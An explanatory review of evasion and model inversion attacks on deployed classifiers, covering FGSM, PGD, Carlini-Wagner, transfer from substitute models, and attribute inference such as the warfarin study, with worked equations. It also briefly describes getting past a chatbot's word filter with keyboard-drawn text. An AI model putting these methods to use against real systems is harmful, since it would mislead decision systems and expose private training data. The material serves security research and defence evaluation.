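# Evasion and model inversion attacks on deployed machine-learning models: goals, access and defences

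## What each attack wants and what it needs

Evasion and model inversion are attacks on trained machine-learning models that are in use. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model gives a wrong answer. For example, a spam filter lets a scam message through, or a face recognition system mistakes one person for another. In a model inversion attack, the attacker uses the model's answers, or the numbers inside it, to recover information about the people or records it learned from, such as a patient's genetic marker or what someone's face looks like. Neither attack changes the model being attacked, which the literature calls the target model. Tampering with a model or its training data is a different kind of attack, called poisoning.

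The two attacks have separate histories. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports early evasion of linear spam filters in 2004 and dates the first effective gradient-based method to 2013. The name "model inversion" is from 2014, when Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, inferred individual patients' genetic markers from a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin.

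### What a classifier takes in and returns

Most target models in this research are classifiers, which take a list of numbers, called features, and return one label from a fixed set. In face recognition, the features are pixel values and the labels are names. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) attacked face models with roughly 10,304 features, each between 0 and 1. They describe prediction as two steps. The model first computes confidence scores, which estimate how likely each label is, and then picks a label, usually the one with the highest score. Commercial prediction services commonly return both the label and the scores, so that customers can tell a sure answer from a doubtful one.

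The scores depend on the model's parameters, the internal numbers set during training. Training uses a measure of error called the loss. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the model's confidence in the correct label, so a confidence of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a confidence of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that show how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter went up slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

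Once the model is in service, its parameters stay fixed, but the calculus used to train it also works on the input. Anyone who can compute how the loss changes with each pixel can adjust the pixels step by step to steer the model towards a chosen answer. Evasion and inversion both exploit this. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks that reconstruct training data, notes that the 2015 face attack minimizes the same loss as training, but over the input instead of the parameters.

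### Three levels of access

An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute gradients exactly. Anyone who downloads an openly published model has this access, as does a customer whose supplier provides the whole model to run locally. An attacker with score access can only send queries and see the confidence scores returned, but can estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time slightly and measuring how much the score changes.

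Label-only access gives the attacker even less information, because they see only the predicted label. Small changes to the input mostly leave the label unchanged, so the attacker has to search for the points where it changes. Even so, recent evasion techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) explains that in label-only inversion, the attacker settles for a representative input of the class because many different inputs share one label.

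Sources use the terms "black-box" and "white-box" differently. Vassilev and colleagues group score access and label-only access together as "black-box", and their white-box attacker also knows the training data. In *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a white-box attacker who can inspect the model's code and properties but not its training data. Only the ICO's definition makes sense for inversion, since an attacker who already had the training data would have nothing to recover.

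Besides access to the model, inversion attacks on images usually depend on auxiliary data, meaning public data that resembles the private training data. Wen and colleagues distinguish attackers with no such data, those with similar data (other people's faces, when the training set contains faces) and those with data from the same distribution (for instance, images of the specific person). An attacker can use auxiliary data to train a generator, a model that turns a short vector of numbers into a realistic image, and then search over vectors instead of raw pixels.

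Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, describe the standard attacker in current high-resolution work as having white-box access, substantial auxiliary data and a generator. Leakage figures from this setting do not carry over directly to someone who only has an account with a prediction service. More access does not always make an attack stronger, though. Generator-based attacks with query access alone can produce better reconstructions than their white-box equivalents, according to *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025).

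It also matters whether the attacker knows about the defence. An adaptive attack is one adjusted to the particular defence it faces. Suppose a defence flattens the loss around each input, so that the gradient is close to zero and a standard attack stalls. The model may still be vulnerable, and an attacker who knows how the defence works can choose a different loss or take larger steps. Smith and colleagues did roughly that to published inversion defences. They replaced the loss in a standard attack and raised its learning rate, which governs the size of the steps, tenfold. They left the target model and the generator unchanged, and recovered more from most of the defended models.

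The lesson was already familiar from evasion. Vassilev and colleagues recount that researchers kept publishing defences they had tested only against weak attacks, and that stronger attacks then broke them. A defended model may resist a fixed attack because the model is safe or because the attack was a poor fit, and evaluators can't tell which without trying an adaptive attack.

### Integrity, privacy and who is harmed

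NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by when they happen and which property of the system they break. Evasion and inversion both happen at deployment, after training. Evasion violates the system's integrity by making it perform against its purpose and produce predictions that suit the attacker. Inversion compromises privacy by leaking restricted information about the training data.

These goals require different capabilities. An evasion attacker must control an input to the system whose decision matters, by getting the file to the malware scanner or the stickers onto the road sign. The attacker can prepare that input elsewhere, using a copy of the model or a substitute they have trained. An inversion attacker does not need the system to act on anything. Some inversion attacks work through queries, and an attacker who has downloaded the model's parameters can run the whole attack on their own machine.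 The ICO warns that a provider who hands over an entire model is less able to monitor it for such attacks.

Successful evasion hurts those who rely on the decision, such as the passengers of a car that misreads a stop sign or a benefits agency that pays an impostor because a face check failed. The ICO observes that such an attack may compromise only the system and involve no personal data, but it gives an exception in which an attacker slightly distorts a face image so that a recognition system identifies one person as another. An innocent person may then bear the consequences. Inversion harms people whose data trained the model. They may never have dealt with the deployed system, and they have no obvious way of noticing the attack.

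It is less clear to what extent inversion harms only those people. The ICO describes model inversion as revealing more about individuals in the training data than generic inferences about people like them. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues argued in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) that much of the inference is generic, and unavoidable in a model that generalizes well. If training uncovers a strong correlation between visible traits and a genetic predisposition, anyone can apply it to any member of the population, including people whose data the developer never had.

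In the warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues predicted genetic markers about 4% more accurately for patients in the training data than for other patients. The model leaked some information specific to the training patients, but this added only modestly to an inference that also worked on other patients.

### One name for two attacks

"Model inversion" refers to two different procedures. In one, attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a particular person's record and wants one missing value. In the warfarin study, the attacker could run the model, knew the patient's stable dose and knew either basic demographics (age, race, height and weight) or everything in the record except the genetic data. The attacker also had summary statistics about the data set and the model's errors.

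Class reconstruction starts from a label. With a face-recognition model, the attacker picks a name the model can output and looks for an image that shows what the training examples under that name look like. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "model inversion" for class reconstruction and list attribute inference as a separate privacy attack, while *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) uses the term for both. The broader usage is common, so a claim about "model inversion" is hard to interpret without knowing which attack its author ran.

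Class reconstruction produces a likeness of a class, which is a likeness of a person only when each class is one person, as in face recognition. A model that sorts X-rays into "pneumonia" and "healthy" may be trained on thousands of patients per label, so a reconstruction would show at best a typical case. Even with one person per class, the result is not an actual training record, as Shokri and colleagues and the NIST taxonomy both state.

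Two other privacy attacks are easy to confuse with inversion. Membership inference tests whether a record that the attacker already has was in the training data. Model extraction uses queries to copy the model's parameters or behaviour. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, point out that an attacker can then invert the copy or use it to craft adversarial examples for evasion.

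### Two searches over a fixed model

An adversarial example is an input altered to cause a wrong prediction. Write f for the target model, L for the loss, x for the original input, y for its correct label and δ for the alteration. The evasion attacker looks for the δ that makes

L(f(x + δ), y)

as large as possible while the size of δ stays within a limit ε. This ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make, measured by a stated distance. Some studies cap the change to any single feature; others cap the straight-line distance between the two inputs. An attacker who wants one specific wrong label lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

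For inversion, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, write the general objective of current attacks as a sum to minimize:

−log P(y | G(w)) + λ · L_prior(w)

Here G is the generator, w is its input vector, and P is the target model's confidence that the generated image G(w) shows the targeted person y. The first term favours images that the model assigns to that person. The second penalises images that look implausible given the auxiliary data, and λ sets its weight.

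Evasion towards a specific label and inversion both raise the model's confidence in a label that the attacker has chosen. They differ in what limits the attacker's search for an input. An evasion attacker has to stay close to the original input, because malware must still run and an altered stop sign must still look like a stop sign to a passer-by. An inversion attacker has no original and relies on a general idea of what a plausible input looks like.

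Because the two attacks are related, an inversion attack can produce an adversarial example instead of a true likeness, as Ho and colleagues show formally. Ordinary evasion produces a Type II adversarial example, in which the model's prediction changes although a person's would not. In a Type I adversarial example, the input changes enough that a person would answer differently, but the model's prediction stays the same. A reconstructed face that looks nothing like the right person, but that the target model confidently assigns to them, fits the Type I definition. High confidence from the target model is therefore weak evidence that an inversion attack has recovered anything.

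### An example with two features

A model small enough to solve by hand shows both searches. It has two features, x₁ and x₂, and computes the score

s = 2x₁ + x₂ − 4.

The model outputs "match" when the score s is positive and "no match" otherwise. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the score into a confidence in a match, between 0 and 1. For the input (1, 1), the score is −1, so the confidence is about 0.27 and the model outputs "no match".

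The evasion attacker wants to turn this answer into "match". The gradient of s is (2, 1), so raising either feature raises the score. Raising both by the same amount d adds 3d to the score, which reaches zero at d = 1/3, so a perturbation budget of 0.34 per feature is enough but 0.3 is not. A budget is only meaningful with a stated distance measure. Under straight-line distance, for example, the shortest successful change follows the gradient to just past (1.4, 1.2), about 0.45 away.

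With white-box access, the attacker reads the slopes 2 and 1 from the formula. With score access, the attacker raises x₁ by 0.1, sees the score rise from −1 to −0.8, and calculates the slope of 2. A label-only attacker who makes the same change gets "no match" before and after, and must keep changing the input until the label changes.

To learn what a "match" looks like, the attacker can search for the input with the highest confidence. The score rises without limit as the features increase, so the search ends at the edge of the allowed range. If each feature can go from 0 to 5, it ends at (5, 5) with a confidence of 0.99998, whether or not anyone has such a record. Deep networks show a similar failure. A direct search over their inputs often yields reconstructions without meaningful content, according to *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025).

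The remedy is a prior, an assumption about which inputs are plausible. Suppose auxiliary data suggests that records cluster around (1, 1). The attacker can then maximize

log σ(s) − ½‖x − (1, 1)‖²,

which rewards confidence in a match and charges for distance from the cluster. At the maximum the two pulls balance, which happens where x = (1, 1) + (1 − σ(s)) · (2, 1). The solution is about (1.67, 1.34), with a score of 0.68 and a confidence of 0.66.

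The search returns (1.67, 1.34), which is not anyone's record. It uses only the finished formula and the assumed centre, so it would return the same point even if the only two matches in the training data were people at (3, 0.5) and (1, 4). With the centre at (2, 2), the same model yields about (2.16, 2.08). A real face model has far more parameters and can hold much more detail about each class, but a reconstruction from it is still a mixture of what the model learned and what the generator supplies.

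Attribute inference on this model means solving for the unknown input. If an attacker knows that a person's x₂ is 1 and that the model returned a score of −1, they can solve 2x₁ + 1 − 4 = −1 to get x₁ = 1. With only the label "no match", the attacker learns that x₁ is at most 1.5. Real models make errors and several values may fit the output, so in practice the attacker weighs each candidate value by how common it is.

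| | Evasion | Attribute inference | Class reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A wrong prediction | One unknown value in a person's record | A likeness of one class's training examples |
| Access | Control of an input, plus any of the three levels of access or a substitute model | Queries are enough | White-box in most current image work; attacks with score or label-only access exist |
| Auxiliary knowledge | Little beyond the original input | The rest of the record, the person's known outcome, how common each value is | The label; usually public data resembling the training data, and a generator |
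| Output | An adversarial example | A guess at the value | A representative input |
| Who is harmed | Those who rely on the decision | The person in the record, sometimes including people outside the training data | Those whose data trained the model |

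## How evasion alters an input when the attacker holds a model

The standard evasion methods assume white-box access, but the inputs they produce can also fool similar models. Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers, using three public collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel photos in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photos in 1,000 classes).

### The problem and its units

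The evasion objective given earlier, maximizing the loss within a perturbation budget, also has a minimum-distance form, in which ‖δ‖ is the size of the alteration:

minimize ‖δ‖ such that the model gives x + δ a label other than y.

The budget form shows whether the model fails within a set limit, while the minimum-distance form shows how far the input has to move before the model fails. In both, x + δ must remain a valid input, which for an image means every pixel value stays in range.

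Two common distance measures are L∞, the largest change to any single value, and L2, the straight-line distance. Image files usually store each colour of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every stored value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. A red value of 100 could become anything from 92 to 108.

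A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and the attacker may change all of them at once. If each changes by the full 8 levels, the L2 distance is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. An attacker with an L2 limit of 1.74 could instead change three values from their minimum to their maximum, which gives a distance of √3, or about 1.73. A model that resists attacks limited by one measure is therefore not guaranteed to resist attacks limited by another.

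The distance also depends on whether the attack is untargeted, so that any wrong label will do, or targeted at one particular label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured the difference on an ImageNet model. Their L2 attack needed an average distance of 0.32 for any wrong label, 0.96 for a label picked at random and 2.22 for the label to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

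### One step, then many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each slope. Every pixel value moves by the whole budget in whichever direction raises the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker subtracts the step instead and uses the loss for the wanted label t:

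x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), t))

On a linear model, no other change within the same L∞ budget does more damage. In the two-feature example above, the most damaging change is to raise both features equally.

Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's score. Suppose a linear model has 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Moving every input by 8/255 in whichever direction raises the score adds 8/255 × 0.1 × 3,072, or about 9.6. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically shifts the score by less than 0.2. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the method to a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. When each pixel could change by up to 0.25, the classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though people could still read the digits.

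Deep networks are not linear, so the slopes at the original image become less accurate as the input moves away from it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₖ), y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. If a step takes a value more than ε from its original, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and may repeat the search from several starting points.

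Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, credited the multi-step idea to earlier work and argued for PGD as the standard test. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist evasion, using a budget of 8/255. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. FGSM cut this to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0% and twenty steps to 45.8%. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

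To check whether PGD was missing inputs with much higher loss, the same researchers ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better. This gives little assurance when a defence makes those gradients useless, a case Carlini and Wagner had already examined.

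### The smallest change that works

The Carlini-Wagner attack starts from the minimum-distance form. Gradient descent cannot handle the condition "the model outputs label t" directly, because a label changes abruptly. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a penalty:

minimize ‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

The Zᵢ are the logits, the raw scores that the network computes for each label before converting them into confidences. While another label has a higher logit than the target label, g is positive and equals the highest logit minus the target's. It reaches zero when the target's logit equals the highest of the others. The constant κ sets how far above the others the attacker wants the target's logit to be, and is zero in the basic attack.

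The weight c balances keeping the change small against making the attack succeed, and the attacker uses a binary search to find the smallest c that works. To keep pixel values in the valid range of 0 to 1, the attacker writes the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w. Any w gives valid values because tanh lies between −1 and 1.

Using logits mattered most against defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the confidence scores of a first. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, distillation made the logits roughly 100 times larger. The confidence scores were then so close to 0 or 1 that their gradient rounded to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic, and attacks that relied on that gradient failed. In its original evaluation, the defence cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's logit-based attack succeeded on every image, although on CIFAR-10 the average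 L2 distance for a random target rose from 0.33 to 0.60.

On undefended networks, the new attack's gain over earlier methods depended on the distance measure. For random targets on CIFAR-10, FGSM succeeded on 51% of images, with an average L∞ change of 0.029. The L∞ version of the new attack and an iterated form of FGSM both succeeded on all images, with average changes of 0.013 and 0.014. Under L2, the new attack's changes were a fifth the size of those from the best earlier method. It typically ran 10 to 100 times slower but took no more than a few minutes per image.

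FGSM alone is now too weak to support a claim of robustness. Evaluators commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, at a single budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of budget can decide which defence looks best. When the budget varied, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the L2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places under L∞.

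One proposal is to run several minimum-distance attacks and keep the smallest successful change for each image. If those changes measure 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05 for four images, robust accuracy is 50% at a budget of 0.03, and it can be calculated for any other budget from the same four measurements. Under L2, the proposed set of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences. Robust accuracy measured this way is still an upper limit, since a better attack might find a smaller change.

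### Crafting the example on a substitute

An attacker without the target's parameters can run PGD or a similar attack on a substitute model and send the altered input to the target. If the target also gets it wrong, the example has transferred. The attacker can prepare the input without querying the target, and may need to submit it only once.

Adversarial examples made on a substitute model are usually weaker against the target, and how much weaker depends on the substitute. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their defended CIFAR-10 network directly with seven steps of PGD, its accuracy fell to 50.0%. Its accuracy was 64.2% on examples made on a separately trained copy with the same defence, and 86.0% on examples made on a copy without the defence, barely below its accuracy on unaltered images.

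*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) reports the same pattern across nine attacks and 181 models. A model is "defended" if its developers tried to make it resist small perturbations. The table shows the target models' average error rates, with perturbation budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The defended substitute is the one with median robustness.

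| Data set and substitute | Error of undefended targets | Error of defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 6.0% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended substitute | 77.4% | 14.8% |
| CIFAR-10, defended substitute | 26.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, no attack | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended substitute | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet, defended substitute | 32.4% | 32.6% |

Attackers did best when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended substitutes, which made defended targets look safer than they were. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack from an undefended substitute raised the error rate of defended targets by 4.6 percentage points, while the strongest from a defended substitute raised it by 17.2.

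The defended substitute's robustness seemed to matter little, but Fenaux and colleagues tested this with only ten substitutes, and the correlations for individual attacks ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. A moderate effect is therefore still possible. The substitutes were also trained on the same public data sets as the targets. An attacker who has to guess the target's training data may do worse.

Research cited by Vassilev and colleagues found that whether an attack transfers from a substitute model to the target depends mainly on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is.

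### Why adversarial examples exist

Transfer is also a clue to why adversarial examples exist. If each network had its own random flaws, an input that fools one would be unlikely to fool another. Transfer is therefore evidence against early explanations, which blamed overfitting or the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. They said that many tiny changes add up, as in the 3,072-input example, and that models that learn the same task end up with similar weights. In one test, they gave a simple linear classifier adversarial examples from a deep network. When both models misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. This account explains how small changes build up, but not why networks give weight to patterns that people cannot see.

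Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answered that those patterns do predict the label. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as a function φ that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if the average of y · φ(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each input. A non-robust feature is useful only when there is no such attack.

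For instance, a faint texture might give y · φ(x) an average of 0.1. If the budget lets an attacker lower that value by 0.3 on every image, the average falls to −0.2 and the texture points to the wrong label. Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy, so it does not discourage a network from using the texture.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 training image a random new label, then perturbed the image until an ordinary network assigned it that label. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs marked "ship" or "truck". A new network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing.

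In a stricter version, they relabelled every image in a given class as the same other class, so that every dog might be labelled a ship. A network that relied on visible shapes would then learn to label dogs as ships and fail the ordinary test. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the perturbations must have carried information about the real classes. The researchers trained five network designs on this set. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the set, as one would expect if shared non-robust features cause transfer.

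The experiments show that such features exist, but not that they explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that another researcher had built examples that do not exploit these features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular trained network. To identify them, the researchers trained four more copies of the network from different random starting values and checked whether an altered image changed the copies' answers too.

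On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks at small perturbation budgets, while attacks with larger budgets mostly exploited non-robust features. Bugs were also fragile. Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes restored the original label for about 86% of examples built not to transfer, but for under 5% of ordinary PGD examples. Because the method treats transfer as the sign of a shared feature, it cannot by itself prove that shared features cause transfer.

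Crawford and colleagues weakened a second piece of evidence. Ilyas and colleagues had trained a network on adversarial examples with correct labels (adversarial training), then rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that network used. A network trained normally on these images was fairly robust. In the 2026 repetition, such a network had a robust accuracy of 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. The rebuilt images evidently still contained non-robust features.

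Others dispute what these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people see, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless quirks of the data set. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are outside the labelling task. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

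The answer affects how much a defence is likely to reduce accuracy. A network will probably become less accurate if it stops using patterns that really predict the label, but removing a blind spot need not reduce accuracy at all.

### Inputs that have to keep working

Images are easy for an attacker to alter because pixel values can move slightly in either direction, and almost any combination of small changes still leaves a picture of the same thing. Other inputs have to meet stricter conditions.

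Altered malware must still run and do its damage. A gradient can show which features of a program to change, but the attacker must then write a working program with the changed features. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study that met this condition for Android malware by defining the attack in terms of changes to actual programs.

**Network traffic** must still deliver its data after it is altered. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) tries to evade censorship by making a blocked application's encrypted traffic pass for that of a specific permitted one. The censor's classifier decides from the first 30 packets of a connection. The evader can pad or delay packets, but cannot shrink them, send them early, or change their number or order. When NetGuise could see all 30 packets before altering any, it succeeded 82.0% of the time on one data set and 81.8% on another. When it had to commit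 to each packet before seeing the next, as in live use, success fell to 33.2% and 5.6%.

An attacker who alters **text** must keep its meaning and can't change a word by an arbitrarily small amount. Vassilev and colleagues describe a chatbot that refuses a request containing a forbidden word but answers when the user draws the word with keyboard characters, although a person would read both requests the same way.

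**Physical objects** must fool the model from different distances and angles and in different light. Researchers have met this condition with black and white stickers on road signs. One method, expectation over transformation, maximizes the average loss over many simulated views:

average over T of L(f(T(x + δ)), y)

Each T is a random change that could occur in camera images, such as a new viewpoint. A pattern that works from only one position raises this average very little, so the search favours patterns that work from many positions.

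## Inferring a hidden attribute from a model's output

Unlike most of the evasion methods above, attribute inference doesn't need gradients. The attacker knows the person's outcome and queries the model once for each possible value of the hidden attribute.

### The warfarin attack

The right dose of warfarin can differ tenfold between patients. Too little may fail to prevent a stroke, and too much can cause bleeding. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, together with age and height, account for 54% of the variation in dose. Researchers therefore publish models that predict a patient's dose from genes, background and medical history, though they often keep the patient data private. Fredrikson and colleagues asked how much of that data an outsider could recover from the model alone.

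They fitted a linear model to the records of 2,644 patients and then tried to infer each patient's variant of one gene. The attacker proceeds in five steps:

1. List every possible record that matches what they know about the patient. If only the gene is missing, there is one record per variant.
2. Run each record through the model to get a predicted dose.
3. Weigh each record by how likely the patient's real dose would be, given that prediction. The model's published error supplies this likelihood.
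4. Multiply the weight by how common each value in the record is in the population.
5. Add up the weights for each variant and choose the variant with the highest total.

In symbols, the total for a variant t is

score(t) = Σ π(y, f(x)) · p₁(x₁) · p₂(x₂) · … · p_d(x_d)

The sum runs over the listed records x that contain t. Here y is the patient's real dose, π is the likelihood from step 3, and pᵢ(xᵢ) is the frequency of the value xᵢ.

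In an example with invented numbers, a marker has value A in 30% of people and B in 70%. For one patient, the model predicts a dose of 28 mg a week with A and 40 mg with B, and the real dose is 30 mg. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 mg, a miss of 2 mg has a weight of exp(−2²/(2 · 8²)), or 0.97, relative to a perfect fit, and a miss of 10 mg has a weight of 0.46. Multiplying these weights by the frequencies gives 0.29 for A and 0.32 for B, so the attacker guesses B, although A fits the dose better.

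If the standard deviation is 5 mg instead, the weights are 0.92 and 0.14, and the products are 0.28 and 0.09. The attacker now guesses A, which has a probability of about 75%. A more accurate dosing model lets the attacker infer the attribute with more confidence.

On the real data, the attack inferred the VKORC1 variant correctly for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. A regression model that Fredrikson and colleagues trained specifically to predict the variant did only about 5 percentage points better than the attack. For CYP2C9, guessing the most common variant was right 75% of the time, and neither the attack nor the purpose-built model improved on that, even though the gene affects the dose.

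Step 4 treats a person's attributes as independent. Fredrikson and colleagues chose this because the attacker knows only how common each value is, not which values occur together, and independence adds no further assumptions. If attributes are independent, no other guess has a lower expected error rate. But real attributes are often correlated, and an attacker with population data could use those correlations without any model.

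### Attacks on classifiers

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart adapted the method to classifiers in 2015. They replaced the error curve with a table of how often the model returns each label for each true label. This method seldom infers a rare value, because the value's low frequency outweighs the evidence from the model.

Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues (2022) tested the 2015 attack in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*. Their target model predicted how happy people were in their marriages from answers to the General Social Survey, and the hidden attribute was whether someone had watched an X-rated film in the past year. About 20% of people had, and the attack identified only 4% of them.

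Their own score-access attack ignores frequencies. It relies on the idea that a model is more likely to be right, and confident, about a record it was trained on than about a version with one wrong entry. The attacker knows the person's true label and queries the model with each candidate value:

- If only one value produces the true label, the attacker chooses that value.
- If several do, the attacker chooses the one with the highest confidence.
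- If none does, the attacker chooses the one for which the model is least confident in its wrong answer.

In the label-only version, the attacker first collects the records for which exactly one value of the hidden attribute makes the model output the true label. The attacker then trains a second model on these to predict the hidden value from the rest of the record, and applies it to all the records.

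The score-access attack found 49% of the people in the survey data who had watched such a film, but only 25% of its "yes" guesses were correct, barely above the 20% expected from random guessing. Results looked better on census data for 35,222 people, where the target model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 and the hidden attribute was whether they were married. The score-access attack was right for 70.3% of people and the label-only attack for 70.1%, compared with 61.3% for the 2015 attack and 52.0% for calling everyone single. These figures are for a decision tree, and a neural network's were similar.

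The detailed counts that Mehnaz and colleagues published suggest that the label-only attack on the neural network labelled every high earner "married" and everyone else "single". That rule would get 24,686 people right, or 70.1%, and the attack produced exactly the same numbers of correct and incorrect guesses in each category. The attacker's second model relied on income alone. The attacker knew each person's income from the start, and the target model supplied the general rule that high earners in this data set tend to be married.

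This also explains why hiding nine other attributes from the attacker made little difference, and why the attack was right for 86% of women but only 62% of men. The attacks worked equally well on people whose records Mehnaz and colleagues had left out of the training data.

Results differed on a survey of 331 people, where the target model predicted how they liked their steak and the attacker tried to infer which of four age groups they belonged to. For 75 people, only one age group made the model output the true label, and the label-only attack was right for 96% of them. Across all 331 people it was right 40% of the time, while always guessing the largest group would be right 28% of the time. The model reproduced 96% of its training labels, which is hard to explain for steak preferences unless it had memorized individual answers. Mehnaz and colleagues had too few records to set any aside,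 so they could not check whether the attack worked on people outside the training data.

### Measuring the risk of being in the training data

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines the attacker's advantage as the success rate on people in the training data minus the success rate on people from the general population. This measure separates the use of memorized records from the use of general rules. An attack that works equally well on both groups has an advantage of zero, however accurate it is.

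For the warfarin attack on a linear model, they derived the advantage exactly in a simple case. The hidden attribute has two equally common values, and changing it moves the prediction by τ. The errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ_S for people in the training data and σ_D for everyone else. Then

advantage = ½ [erf(τ / (2√2 σ_S)) − erf(τ / (2√2 σ_D))]

where erf is the error function, which gives the share of a bell curve within a certain distance of its centre. Suppose, as in the illustration above, that the marker moves the dose by 12 mg, and that the standard deviation is 5 mg for training patients and 8 mg for others. With equally common values, the attacker is right for 88% of training patients and 77% of others, an advantage of 0.11.

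If the marker moved the dose by 60 mg instead, the attacker would be right almost every time for both groups. The advantage would fall to nearly zero, although the model would expose everyone's marker. The advantage measures only the extra risk to people in the training data, so a low value does not mean their attributes are safe.

Yeom and colleagues also used membership inference to infer attributes. The attacker fills in each candidate value, runs the membership test on each completed record, and keeps the values for which the test identifies the record as training data. If several remain, the attacker chooses the most common one. On real data, this beat the warfarin attack by a wide margin when the model overfitted, that is, when the model was much more accurate on its training data than on new data. Conversely, an attacker who can infer attributes better for training records than for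 others can use that difference to detect membership, with exactly the same advantage.

### Comparing the attack with a guess

None of this establishes what the attacker gains from the model. Anyone with suitable population data can estimate a missing value from the known ones, as statisticians have done since the 1970s to fill gaps in surveys. This is imputation, and it is a tougher baseline than naming the most common value. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared it with the published attacks on two large data sets:

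- **Texas-100X** has 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals. The target model predicted which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had.
- **Census19** has 1,676,013 records from the 2019 US census database. The target model predicted whether someone earned more than $90,000.

Each target model was a small neural network trained on 50,000 records. When the attacker had plenty of population data, the score-access attack of Mehnaz and colleagues beat imputation only for gender in the census data, by 63% to 59%. It lost on the other three attributes tested. For race in the census data, it was right 6% of the time, compared with 78% for always guessing the most common race.

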